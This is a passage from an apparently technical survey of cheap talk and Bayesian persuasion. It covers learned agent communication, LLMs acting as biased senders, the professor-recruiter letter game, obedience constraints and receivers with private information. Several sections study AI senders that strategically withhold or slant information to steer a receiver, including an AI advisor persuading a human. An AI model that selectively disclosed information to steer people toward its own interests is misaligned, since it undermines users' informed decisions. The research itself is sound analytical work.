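The ordinary sum cannot distinguish the first two outcomes, while the sum of squares rates the even split clearly better. But the sum of squares still ranks manipulation above silence at every bias up to about 127°. Noukhovitch and colleagues present it as a heuristic and warn that the run it selects may still be manipulative, as happened with their first version of the numerical messages. They advise checking directly that each agent does better than it would without messages.

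### Why one negotiator kept quiet

The same check helps explain the negotiation result. When Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the game without a channel, the agent that moved first took nearly all the items, and adding the symbols made almost no difference. Cao and colleagues had seen selfish agents with symbols alternate between taking everything and getting nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce that pattern, even after several weeks of trying with help from the original team.

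One experiment tested whether inventing a language was simply too hard by replacing the symbols with an easier choice. For each of the three types of item, an agent could reveal or hide the quantity in its current proposal. The second agent tried to communicate, but the first hid everything. Hiding was in the first agent's interest because it earned more when neither agent could see the other's proposals than when both could.

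Under the original rule, an agent could accept a proposal it had not seen, and the second agent learned to accept whatever the first proposed. The researchers then changed the rule so that the game ended only when an agent repeated the proposal the other had just made. Without a communication channel, the agents could now agree only by chance, and both did badly. When they could exchange symbols, each earned clearly more, although their rewards fluctuated and the total remained low.

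This experiment shows that agents with separate rewards can learn to use cheap talk in negotiation, but not that they could have done so in the original game, because the new rule gave them the shared problem of matching their proposals and removed the first agent's advantage from staying silent. The agents' values for the items came from the same distribution as before, but the rule changed how well each agent could do without messages, and that was enough to get an agent that had hidden everything to communicate.

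### Common interest across thousands of games

The circle and the negotiation game are only two examples, and the experimenters chose them. To look for a general pattern, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated games at random in *Communication and Common Interest* (2013). Each game has three equally likely states, three messages and three acts, and every combination of state and act gives each agent a random whole-number payoff from 0 to 99.

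They measured common interest as C, the share of pairs of acts that both agents rank in the same order, counted over three pairs in each state and nine in all. C is 1 if the agents rank the acts identically in every state and 0 if their rankings are always reversed. For each of the ten possible values of C, they searched 1,500 games by computer for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts depend on the state. Since the receiver sees only the messages, such an equilibrium requires informative messages and a receiver that uses them.

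The share of games with an informative equilibrium rose steadily with C. It did not reach 100% even at C = 1, because in about one game in nine the same act is best in every state. The receiver can then do as well as possible alone, and the messages are useless to it however much the agents agree. At C = 0, a few games still had an informative equilibrium. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez give a simplified example, with the sender's payoff first in each cell:

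| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In one equilibrium, the sender sends message X in state 1 and message Y in state 3, and chooses between them with equal probability in state 2. The receiver responds to X with act 1. It would prefer act 3 if it knew the state was 1, but X might also mean state 2, where act 3 would give it nothing. It responds to Y with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

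Neither agent gains from this exchange, since the sender earns 3 on average and the receiver about 3.33, the same as if the receiver ignored the messages and always chose act 1. Messages can therefore carry a good deal of information and change the receiver's actions without raising joint reward. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez counted games in which the receiver can use information, whether or not the pair benefits, so the rise in that count with C is only indirect evidence about joint reward.

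C also does not depend on the size of the payoffs. The box game from the introduction has C = 0 even though it has a compromise box, so C = 0 is a much weaker condition than exactly opposed rewards.

A learning process may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, tested this with a model of evolving populations, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. They ran 15 million simulations across the ten values of C and recorded whether, at the end, the receivers' acts still depended on the state. The share of simulations in which they did had a correlation of 0.999 with the earlier equilibrium results across the ten values.

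Despite this match, the results differ at C = 0. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith found that a small minority of simulations kept exchanging information there, but none was approaching an equilibrium. Most settled into lasting cycles, and others appeared chaotic. In one cycle they describe in detail, the receivers shift towards the act that best exploits the current messages, the senders change their messages to exploit that act, and the receivers soon adjust in turn. At the one point in the cycle for which they give full strategies, both sides earn slightly more than they would without communication: 36.6 rather than 35.7 for the sender, and 47.8 rather than 45.7 for the receiver.

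When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added a little random mutation between strategies, this communication died out in every simulation at C = 0.

### Language models as biased senders

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put large language models in the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the state is a point on a line. They gave eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. They used five biases from 0 to 0.12 and the same 200 random states in each condition, and collected 39,569 messages. The receiver was a statistical program that they fitted afterwards to estimate the state from each model's messages.

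Most models announced the state plus their own bias. At a bias of 0.01, for example, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The receiver could subtract the bias and recover the state almost exactly. The table shows how much information the messages carried, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full disclosure. These scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it too often broke the required format.

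| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Information in the finest equilibrium | Sender's median loss | Sender's loss in the finest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

As the bias rose, the models' messages became less informative, as the trained networks' messages had, but the drop was far smaller than the equilibrium predicts. Both agents did better than in the most informative equilibrium. The sender gained nothing by exaggerating, but the detail in its messages helped both agents. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, instead of stressing honesty, had a negligible effect.

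Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested the models after telling them how many intervals the finest equilibrium has. With this hint, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did. The hint raised the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, because the receiver was already correctly interpreting the more detailed messages that the models sent without it.

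The hint also exposed a flaw in the original measurements. The receiver program treated the message "Interval 7" as the number 7, on the same scale as reports of the state. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the correct intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program gave them an information score of only 0.17. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected the program, the score was 0.54, about what the equilibrium predicts. A low score can therefore mean that the researchers' receiver program misinterpreted informative messages.

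The models answered each request separately and never saw how the receiver responded. A sender that learned from its rewards would learn that the receiver was subtracting b and start adding 2b. The experiment therefore shows how language models communicate before they can learn from the game. It doesn't test whether their messages would stay this informative after training against a receiver that also learns.

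## Committing in advance to a signalling policy

When a sender commits to its signalling policy, the receiver can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is after seeing a message. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of this is called Bayesian persuasion.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor designs the investigation but has to report whatever it finds. His best design incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

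Dughmi, in *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (2017), turned this example into a story about a recommendation letter, which later learning experiments adopted.

### One strong student in three

A professor writes letters to a recruiter about students, one in three of whom is strong. Only the professor knows which ones. The recruiter earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and earns 0 for hiring nobody. The professor earns 1 for every hire, strong or weak. Without letters, the recruiter would lose an average of ⅓ per student hired, so it hires nobody.

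Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a share q of the weak ones. Out of every three students, the professor then recommends one strong student and, on average, 2q weak ones. A recommended student is strong with probability 1/(1 + 2q), and the recruiter is willing to hire if this is at least ½. The professor can therefore set q as high as ½.

| Professor's policy | Professor | Recruiter | Joint reward |
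|---|---|---|---|
| No letters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honesty (q = 0) | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Recommend a quarter of the weak students | ½ | ⅙ | ⅔ |
| Recommend half of the weak students | ⅔ | 0 | ⅔ |
| Recommend everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the recruiter follows the letters, the professor earns (1 + 2q)/3 and the recruiter earns (1 − 2q)/3, which always add up to ⅔. Each weak hire gives the professor 1 and costs the recruiter 1, so lying moves reward from one to the other without destroying any. Once q exceeds ½, the recruiter stops hiring and the joint reward drops to zero. At exactly ½ there is still a joint gain of ⅔ over silence, but no mutual gain, because the recruiter earns no more than it would without letters. (At ½ the recruiter is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it hires.)

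The constant total depends on the payoffs that Dughmi chose. If a weak hire costs the recruiter some other amount, the professor's best policy still leaves the recruiter with nothing, but the total changes:

| Recruiter's loss from a weak hire | Weak students the professor recommends | Joint reward | Joint reward under honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | All | 1 | ⅔ |
| 1 | Half | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 2 | A quarter | ½ | ⅔ |

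The professor's lies reduce joint reward when a weak hire does the employer a lot of harm, and increase it when the harm is small. In the top row, the letters carry no information, although the agents' interests are closer there than in the other rows. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the general point that a sender whose interests are closer to the receiver's may reveal less, because it needs less information to get the action it wants.

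The professor wants every student hired, so without commitment the only equilibrium is babbling, and the recruiter never hires anyone. The entire joint gain of ⅔ therefore comes from commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than commitment does, so the sender's gain under commitment is also an upper limit on the gain from cheap talk.

Dughmi defends the commitment assumption, particularly for automated senders. A company could publish the source code of its signalling policy, and users could check over time that the messages match it. A sender that interacts with many receivers may also want a reputation for credibility.

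### Why the sender takes everything

Whatever policy the professor announces, the recruiter's belief after reading a letter must on average equal its belief beforehand, which is ⅓. The professor wants this belief to reach ½ as often as possible. Raising it for some students requires lowering it for others, and lowering it all the way to 0 lets the professor raise it to ½ for the most students. Letters that raise the belief to ½ for two-thirds of students and lower it to 0 for the rest give an average of ⅓.

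Kamenica and Gentzkow turn this into a general method. They plot the sender's expected reward against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that lies nowhere below the plot. The height of that curve at the initial belief is the highest expected reward the sender can achieve through persuasion. If the plot is concave, the sender does best by revealing nothing, and if it is convex, by revealing everything. Dughmi notes that the plot is convex when the agents' rewards are identical and concave when they sum to zero.

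The method also explains why the recruiter gains nothing. The recruiter rejects only students it is certain are weak. It is indifferent between hiring and rejecting the students it hires, because if it strictly preferred to hire them, the professor could have recommended a few more weak students. This would change if the recruiter could also run its own test.

Commitment doesn't always produce a joint gain, even when one is available. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist decides how informative a study to commission for a politician. The politician wants the policy to equal the state ω. The lobbyist wants it to equal αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed extreme policy and α measures how far the lobbyist's target moves with the state. The lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study if α is above ½ and no study if α is below ½, regardless of the position of ω\*.

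When a study reduces the politician's expected squared error by one unit, the lobbyist's reward changes by 2α − 1, so the two agents' joint reward rises by 2α. At α = ¼, the politician would gain 1 and the lobbyist would lose ½, so the lobbyist commits to silence even though full disclosure would raise the total. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the sender's target moves one for one with the state, so a sender that could commit would reveal everything.

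### How honest the advice has to be

Sreenivas and Larson put the obedience constraint in a form that also applies to tasks with many steps. Three quantities determine how low their sender can set p, the probability that it recommends the receiver's best action instead of its own:

- V_RR is the receiver's expected reward over an episode if it follows the policy that is best for itself, worked out with everything the sender knows.
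- V_RS is the receiver's expected reward if it follows the policy that is best for the sender.
- U0 is the receiver's outside option.

A receiver that follows the advice earns p·V_RR + (1 − p)·V_RS, and this must be at least U0. Solving for p gives the smallest commitment probability that the receiver will accept:

p_min = (U0 − V_RS) / (V_RR − V_RS)

The sender's own reward falls as p rises, so it chooses p_min. If the formula gives a negative number, even entirely selfish advice is better for the receiver than acting alone, and the sender sets p to 0.

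In the letter game, the recruiter's best policy is to hire only strong students, so V_RR = ⅓. The professor's best policy is to have everyone hired, so V_RS = −⅓. The outside option is 0, so p_min = (0 + ⅓)/(⅓ + ⅓) = ½. Both policies hire every strong student, so choosing between them with equal probability means the professor recommends all the strong students and half of the weak ones, as before. If the recruiter could earn ⅙ on its own, p_min would rise to ¾.

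Sreenivas and Larson also solve the letter game directly in their appendix. They state that the professor's payoff decreases as the professor recommends more weak students, but by their formula it increases. This error does not affect the solution. Only the obedience constraint keeps the professor from recommending everyone.

A more important limitation is that the formula compares following all of the advice with following none of it. The standard obedience constraint is stricter because it applies to each message separately. Suppose the recruiter fills two kinds of post, and the professor is honest about candidates for one kind but recommends everyone for the other. Following every letter earns the recruiter ⅓ − ⅓ = 0 per pair of candidates, which satisfies the formula. But a recruiter who can tell the posts apart will follow only the honest letters and earn ⅓. If the receiver can choose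 which advice to follow, the sender may have to be more honest than p_min implies.

### What two bandits learned

Sreenivas and Larson tested whether learning agents would find the professor's best policy. Their professor was a bandit with 63 arms. Each arm paired a chance of recommending a strong student (0, ½ or 1) with a chance of recommending a weak one (0 to 1 in steps of 0.05). The professor chose an arm at the start of each episode and kept to it for 50 letters. The recruiter was a contextual bandit that saw the professor's policy and the letter before deciding whether to hire.

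Both agents used discounted UCB, a method that favours options whose value is still uncertain and gives less weight to older results. Each trial lasted 200,000 interactions, and Sreenivas and Larson averaged the results over 100 trials.

The professor quickly settled on two policies. Under one, it recommended every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. Under the other, it recommended no strong students and 55% of the weak ones. The students without a recommendation were then all the strong ones and 45% of the weak ones, so the lack of a recommendation signalled "strong" and the best response was to hire them. The two policies are the same code with the labels swapped. Dughmi explains that a signal gets its meaning only from how the sender uses it, so neither version is more natural to a learner that starts from nothing.

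The policy probably uses 45% because at 50% the recruiter is indifferent between hiring and not hiring, so it has no reason to learn to hire. At 45%, one step lower, hiring earns it about 0.05 per recommended student.

On average the professor earned 0.54 and the recruiter 0.06, for a joint reward of 0.60. If both had always followed the 45% policy, they would have earned 0.63 and 0.03, for a joint reward of 0.67. These payoffs imply that the recruiter hired about 90% of the strong students and 36% of the weak ones, so the joint loss came from not hiring the other 10% of strong students. The likely cause is continued experimentation. This may also explain why the recruiter did better than it would have under the 45% policy, since the professor tried some more honest policies.

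When Sreenivas and Larson used steps of 0.02 instead, the professor had 153 arms to explore and its average reward fell to 0.45. According to their appendix, professors in this version who recommended every strong student also recommended 52% to 62% of the weak ones, while those who recommended no strong students recommended 38% to 48% of the weak ones. The two ranges appear to be swapped, because the recruiter would lose by hiring in both cases.

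The experiment shows that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy to commit to. But the recruiter saw that policy before every decision, so the agents never had to establish trust by themselves.

### Learning without an announcement

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried to do without the announcement. They defined a Markov signalling game, in which each step runs as follows:

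1. The sender observes the full state, and the receiver observes only part of it.
2. The sender draws a message from its signalling policy.
3. The receiver chooses an action based on the message and its own observation.
4. The state and the action determine both agents' rewards and the next state.

Without an announcement, the receiver has to learn from its rewards how to respond to each message.

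Their first contribution was the signalling gradient, a rule for updating the sender. An ordinary policy gradient would treat the message as the sender's action. Lin and colleagues add a term for the receiver's response. If φ is the sender's policy and π the receiver's, the update is proportional to the average of

W(s, a) × [∇ log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, σ)]

Here s is the state, o the receiver's observation, σ the message and a the receiver's action. W(s, a) is the sender's expected return after that action. ∇ gives the change in the sender's parameters that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. The second term is meant to capture how the sender's parameters affect the receiver's choice.

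Lin and colleagues say that the ordinary gradient is biased because it omits this effect. This is doubtful if the receiver's policy stays fixed during the update, because the estimated value of a message already averages over the receiver's responses to it. The extra term may still help in practice. It made no clear difference in the letter game, but Lin and colleagues found it essential in a task where the sender guides a receiver around a small grid.

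#### Constraints that keep the receiver listening

They also built obedience into the sender's training. Under the standard constraint, when the sender recommends an action, no other action may be better for the receiver on average across the states in which the sender makes that recommendation. The *extended* obedience constraints apply to messages of any kind. For every pair of messages σ and σ′, the receiver's usual response to σ must serve it at least as well, on average across the states in which the sender sends σ, as its usual response to σ′ would.

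Training penalizes the sender whenever it violates a constraint. The penalty makes the sender more likely to send a message in states where the receiver benefits from its response to that message. The sender therefore becomes more honest until it satisfies the constraint, after which its own reward again determines what it learns.

Lin and colleagues compared five training methods on the letter game, with at least 15 random seeds each. One was DIAL, an earlier method that trains the sender with feedback from the receiver's learning and ignores the sender's own reward. The table gives the theoretical payoffs of the outcome that each method reached:

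| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Recruiter | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient or signalling gradient alone | Recruiter hires nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Either gradient with obedience constraints | Professor recommends just under half of the weak students | Just under ⅔ | Just above 0 | ⅔ |

Without the constraints, the agents reached the worst outcome for both. Lin and colleagues attribute this to early training, when messages are mostly random and the receiver learns to ignore them. But better training might not have helped for long, because without commitment no equilibrium of this game leads to any hiring. A professor that maximises only its own reward will keep recommending more weak students until the recruiter ignores its recommendations.

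The constraints therefore have much the same effect as commitment, although Lin and colleagues say that their approach removes the need for the commitment assumption. Nobody announces a policy, but training prevents the sender from exploiting a trusting receiver. If a developer removed the penalty after training, the professor could gain at first by recommending everyone. The method also requires access to the receiver's policy and an estimate of its rewards during training, which is realistic in a simulation but less so between competing companies.

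DIAL and the constrained methods produce the same joint reward, so the choice between them only determines who gets it. A developer can also choose a split in between by requiring that the messages benefit the receiver by some minimum margin. In the letter game, guaranteeing the recruiter a margin of 0.1 would reduce the share of weak students that the professor recommends from 50% to 35%. Lin and colleagues found that larger margins and heavier penalties made the professor more honest. They suggest such a margin partly because a far-sighted recruiter might refuse to hire for a while to force the professor to reveal more.

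The margin also rules out babbling. A receiver that ignores all messages responds to each in the same way, so babbling satisfies the ordinary constraints with equality, but it fails once the messages must make the receiver strictly better off.

#### Why orders breed distrust

In the standard theory, the sender loses nothing by limiting itself to one message per action. If several messages lead the receiver to the same action, the sender can merge them into a single recommendation. Lin and colleagues argue that this limit causes problems when both agents are learning.

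If the sender only tells the receiver what to do, the receiver must either obey or ignore the advice. A learning sender will sometimes violate the obedience constraint, and a receiver that has lost reward by obeying learns to ignore the advice. The sender then cannot get the receiver to obey again, because changing the advice has no effect on a receiver that ignores it.

A message that describes the state gives both agents more flexibility than one that tells the receiver what to do. If the sender on the grid says "go left" when the receiver's apple is on the right, the order is useless to a receiver that wants the apple. If the sender instead indicates where objects are, the receiver can use the part of the message that helps it and choose its own route. Several messages can also lead to the same action, so the sender can adjust its policy gradually. Lin and colleagues prove that the extended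 constraints have the same optimum as the standard ones, so the richer messages do not change the best result the sender can aim for.

The letter game can't test this argument, because it has only two messages and two actions. Sreenivas and Larson's recruiter also learned to follow plain recommendations, but it could see the policy that produced them. Such recommendations may therefore be a problem mainly for receivers that have to judge the advice from experience while its quality is still changing.

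Lin and colleagues also found that the professor used message 1 for strong students with some random seeds and message 0 with others. The recruiter learned the right meaning in each case.

### When the sender does not know the receiver

A professor can choose the best q only if they know what the recruiter believes about students in general. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a sender that has to learn this belief from the receiver's actions.

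In the letter game, a recruiter that thinks a share m of students are strong will hire on a recommendation as long as q is at most m/(1 − m). If the professor tries q = ½, hiring shows that m is at least ⅓, and declining shows that it is at most ⅓. The professor can quickly narrow down m by choosing each new q to split the remaining range of possible values.

It then has to leave a margin for error. Suppose the professor estimates m as 0.33 when it is really 0.32. The highest acceptable q is 0.47, but the professor sets q at 0.49 and gets no hires. Li and Lin therefore adjust the policy so it works for every belief close to the estimate. They prove that the sender's total shortfall, compared with a sender that knew the belief from the start, grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Their guarantee also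 covers a receiver that misleads the sender on purpose, provided that the receiver values future rewards less than present ones.

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) replaces the simple messages with text. One language model plays the professor and writes a full letter, and another plays the recruiter. The recruiter also sees a description of the professor's writing style, which serves as the announced signalling policy.

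### What a persuaded receiver can count on

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) asked how much a receiver can gain from a sender that chooses the signalling policy that is best for itself. In their model, the state is a string of n bits. The receiver guesses every bit and earns one point for each correct guess. The sender, which they interpret as an AI system advising a person, sees the string and earns one point for each bit the receiver guesses is 1.

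When the game uses a single bit that has a one-in-three chance of being 1, it is the same as the letter game. Without messages, the receiver guesses 0 and is right two-thirds of the time. Under the sender's best policy, the receiver guesses 1 two-thirds of the time and is still right two-thirds of the time.

With more bits, the receiver may gain from the sender's messages, but Yachbes and Tardos prove an upper limit. If the receiver would get R0 of the n bits right on average without messages, it can get at most (n + R0)/2 right with them, which closes half of the gap between its unaided score and a perfect one. Since the receiver can get at least half of the bits right on average without help, messages can raise its score by at most 50%.

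The proof first bounds the joint reward. When a bit is 0, a correct guess gives the receiver 1 and a wrong guess gives the sender 1, so the pair earns 1 either way. When a bit is 1, the pair earns 2 from a correct guess and nothing from a wrong one. The joint reward therefore cannot exceed n plus the expected number of 1s.

Yachbes and Tardos then describe a policy that guarantees the sender a certain share of this total. The sender draws a second string at random from the same distribution and shows the receiver both strings without saying which is real. Wherever at least one string has a 1, the receiver has no reason to prefer 0, so it can guess 1. An optimal sender must earn at least as much as it would from this policy, so the receiver can get at most the rest of the total.

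If the bits are independent, the receiver gains nothing, because the sender can treat each bit as a separate letter game. If the bits are related, a message about one bit may also reveal something about another, so the sender can't always leave the receiver indifferent about each. In a six-bit example from Yachbes and Tardos, the receiver's score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a gain of 26%. The largest possible gain over all distributions is unknown, but it lies between 26% and 50%.

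These results limit what the receiver can gain, but they don't guarantee that it gains anything. When several policies are equally good for the sender, Yachbes and Tardos count the one that is best for the receiver. The receiver's gain in the six-bit example depends on that choice. Five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so with no message the receiver may as well guess 1 for each of them. The sender then earns 5, the same as it earns from the policy that raises the receiver's score to 3.9. Since the sender does just as well by staying silent, the receiver can count only on the 3.1 that it would earn alone.

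## Why the receiver's own information changes what is revealed

In the letter game, the recruiter knows nothing about a student except what the professor writes. If the recruiter also interviews each student, the game changes in three ways, which do not all move the joint reward in the same direction.

The recruiter can earn something from interviews alone, which raises the value of its outside option. It then needs better advice before it will follow the professor, so the professor must be more honest to satisfy the obedience constraint.

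Interviews also let the recruiter hire the recommended students who interview well and reject the rest, instead of having to treat all recommended students alike. The professor then has to decide whether to write letters strong enough to outweigh a bad interview.

Finally, the letters have less to add. A recruiter whose interviews are never wrong already hires every strong student and no weak ones, so even a perfectly honest letter cannot improve its decisions.

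### A recruiter with a private test

Suppose the interview gives the right result with probability q, so it is no better than a coin toss at q = 0.5 and always right at q = 1. The professor knows q but never sees the result. The rest of the game is as before, and one student in three is strong.

In *Optimal information disclosure*, Kolotilin (2018) solved this game for a school and an employer when one student in five is strong. The figures below are new calculations using the same method for the one-in-three game.

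Let x be the chance that a student is strong, judging by the letter alone. After a good test, the recruiter hires if xq ≥ (1 − x)(1 − q), which simplifies to x ≥ 1 − q. After a bad test, it hires only if x ≥ q. At q = 0.8, the recruiter hires whatever the test result if x is at least 80%, hires only after a good test if x is at least 20% but below 80%, and never hires if x is below 20%.

Only two kinds of letter are therefore worth writing for students the professor hopes to place. A glowing letter sets x at q and always leads to a hire. A lukewarm letter sets x at 1 − q and leads to a hire only if the test is good, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), or 32% at q = 0.8. A letter that set x between these two values would use up credibility for little return.

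Credibility is limited because x must average ⅓ across all students, so the professor has a fixed total of x to divide among the letters. A glowing letter uses q of that total and brings one hire, or 1/q hires per unit of x. A lukewarm letter uses 1 − q and brings 2q(1 − q) hires, or 2q per unit. These ratios are the slopes of lines drawn from the origin to the two jumps in Kamenica and Gentzkow's plot of the sender's reward against the receiver's belief. The professor should first use the letter with the steeper line. The slopes are equal when q² = ½, or q ≈ 0.707.

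Below that accuracy, the professor recommends all the strong students and as many weak ones as the budget allows. The other weak students get letters that reveal they are weak. At q = 0.7, the professor recommends 21% of the weak students, down from 50% when the test is useless.

Above that threshold, lukewarm letters achieve more per unit of budget. Giving one to every student would leave some of the budget unused, so the professor gives some students glowing letters instead. At q = 0.8, 53% of the strong students and 7% of the weak ones get a glowing letter, and all the others get a lukewarm one.

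| Test accuracy q | Recruiter without letters | Recruiter with letters | Professor with letters | Joint reward without letters | Joint reward with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0.7 | 0.033 | 0.190 | 0.476 | 0.467 | 0.667 |
| 0.72 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.471 | 0.533 | 0.604 |
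| 0.9 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.419 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

Up to the switch, a more accurate test raises the recruiter's reward and lowers the professor's. The professor has to write letters that would convince a recruiter who has just seen a bad test result, so the recruiter gains whenever the result is good.

At the switch, the recruiter's reward drops from 0.195 to 0.040 because the professor no longer always tries to persuade a recruiter who has seen a bad test result. To earn 0.195 again, the recruiter needs a test that is right about 86% of the time. The joint reward also falls, from 0.667 to 0.512. It depends only on how many strong students get jobs, because a strong hire earns the pair 2 in total and a weak hire earns them 0. Strong students with glowing letters are all hired, but those with lukewarm letters are turned away if they have a bad test result.

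Above the switch at q = 0.707, the recruiter does no better with the letters than if it ignored them and hired everyone with a good test, because neither kind of letter gives it a strict reason to do otherwise. Only the professor still gains from them, so letters benefit both only when q is between 0.5 and 0.707.

In Kolotilin's version, the employer's reward drops to zero at the same accuracy. Without a transcript, the employer would hire no one, because only one student in five is strong and the test is right only 70.7% of the time. It therefore has no outside option. The school does better as the test's accuracy rises from 70.7% to 80%, because a good result becomes more convincing and the school can give a passable grade to more weak students. Kolotilin suggests that employers may benefit from unreliable interviews, since these lead schools to disclose more.

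### Whether the professor can see the result

The joint loss depends on the test being private. Suppose the professor sees each result before writing. At q = 0.8, a student with a good result is strong with probability ⅔, so the recruiter hires without any persuasion from the professor. A student with a bad result is strong with probability 1/9. In this group, the professor recommends all the strong students and one in eight of the weak ones, the largest share at which the recruiter will still hire everyone recommended.

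| Test accuracy q | Who sees the result | Professor | Recruiter | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Both | 0.633 | 0.033 | 0.667 |
| 0.7 | Recruiter only | 0.476 | 0.190 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | Both | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | Recruiter only | 0.471 | 0.133 | 0.604 |

With a shared test result, the recruiter earns exactly its outside option, every strong student gets a job, and a better test only moves reward from the professor to the recruiter. *Experimental design to persuade* (Kolotilin, 2015) shows more generally that the sender's welfare falls as public information becomes more precise.

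When the result is private, the recruiter can reject recommended students in ways the professor cannot foresee. At q = 0.7, privacy raises the recruiter's reward by 0.157 and lowers the professor's by the same amount. At q = 0.8, it lowers the professor's reward by 0.062 and leaves the recruiter's unchanged.

The pair can earn at most 0.667. Without letters, they earn nothing if the test is useless, 0.533 at q = 0.8, and 0.600 at q = 0.9. The most that letters could add therefore falls as the test improves, from 0.667 to 0.133 and then to 0.067.

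If the professor cannot see the test result, it might ask the recruiter, but the recruiter has a reason to lie. Suppose q = 0.8 and a student has tested well. If the recruiter reports this truthfully, the professor's letter adds no information, and the recruiter earns 0.333 on average by hiring. If the recruiter claims the test went badly, the professor writes the stricter letters meant for students who tested badly. The recruiter then avoids hiring seven in eight of the weak students and earns 0.625 on average.

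In *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, Guo and Shmaya study a receiver with private information about a project's quality. Under the sender's best policy, each type of receiver accepts the project over some interval of qualities, and the interval for a more optimistic receiver contains the interval for a less optimistic one. They show that this policy remains the best even if the sender can ask for the receiver's information and tailor its disclosure to the answer.

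### Private preferences

A receiver may instead have private information about its own preferences. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016), the receiver chooses whether to act. Acting brings a benefit ω, which the receiver does not know, at a cost r, which only the receiver knows. Knowing r does not help it predict ω.

If the sender knew the cost r and only wanted the receiver to act, the receiver would gain nothing on average, as in the original letter game. Suppose the benefit ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and r is 0.7. The sender would recommend acting whenever ω is above 0.4, because the average benefit would then be 0.7, just enough to cover the cost.

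A sender that does not know r cannot set the cut-off as precisely as one that does. It could ask the receiver for r and tailor its disclosure to the answer, but Kolotilin and colleagues prove that this does no better than giving every type of receiver the same information. Their proof requires that the receiver has only two actions and that its reward rises in proportion to the state, and they show that the equivalence fails with more than two actions.

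Suppose the sender cares about the receiver's welfare as well as its action. For a broad class of distributions of the cost, including the bell curve, the sender's best policy is to reveal the value of ω when it is below a threshold and say only "high" when it is above. The threshold rises, and the sender discloses more, if the agents' interests become more aligned or every type of receiver becomes harder to persuade.

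The second result is the outside-option effect in another form. The first contrasts with the letter game with an uninformed recruiter, where closer interests could lead to less disclosure because the professor knew exactly how little information would get a student hired. When the sender is unsure how little is enough, small changes in what it discloses win over some receivers and lose others, and the sender may gain from sharing more.

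### Cheap talk with an informed receiver

In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2024) gives the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's game a private signal and finds that this makes the sender more tempted to exaggerate.

In her opening example, the state is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the sender wants the receiver's action to be ⅓ higher than the state. If the receiver has no signal, the sender can credibly reveal whether the state is 0. When the state is 0, claiming that it is higher would lead the receiver to choose ¾, which is further from the sender's target of ⅓ than 0 is. The receiver's expected loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

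Now the receiver has a signal that matches the state 70% of the time and is never off by more than one step. If the sender claims the state is one of the higher two when it is actually 0, the receiver's signal usually points to a low state and the receiver chooses ½; otherwise it chooses 0.65. Both actions are closer to the sender's target than 0 is, so the sender always makes the claim and the receiver learns nothing from it. The receiver is left with only its signal, and its loss rises to 6/85, or about 0.071.

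The sender does worse too, since its expected loss is still the receiver's plus b². The sum of the two losses rises from 0.194 to 0.252. Both agents would prefer the sender to be able to promise honesty. In the letter game, by contrast, the professor chooses the less informative policy because that policy benefits the professor.

#### Two opposing effects

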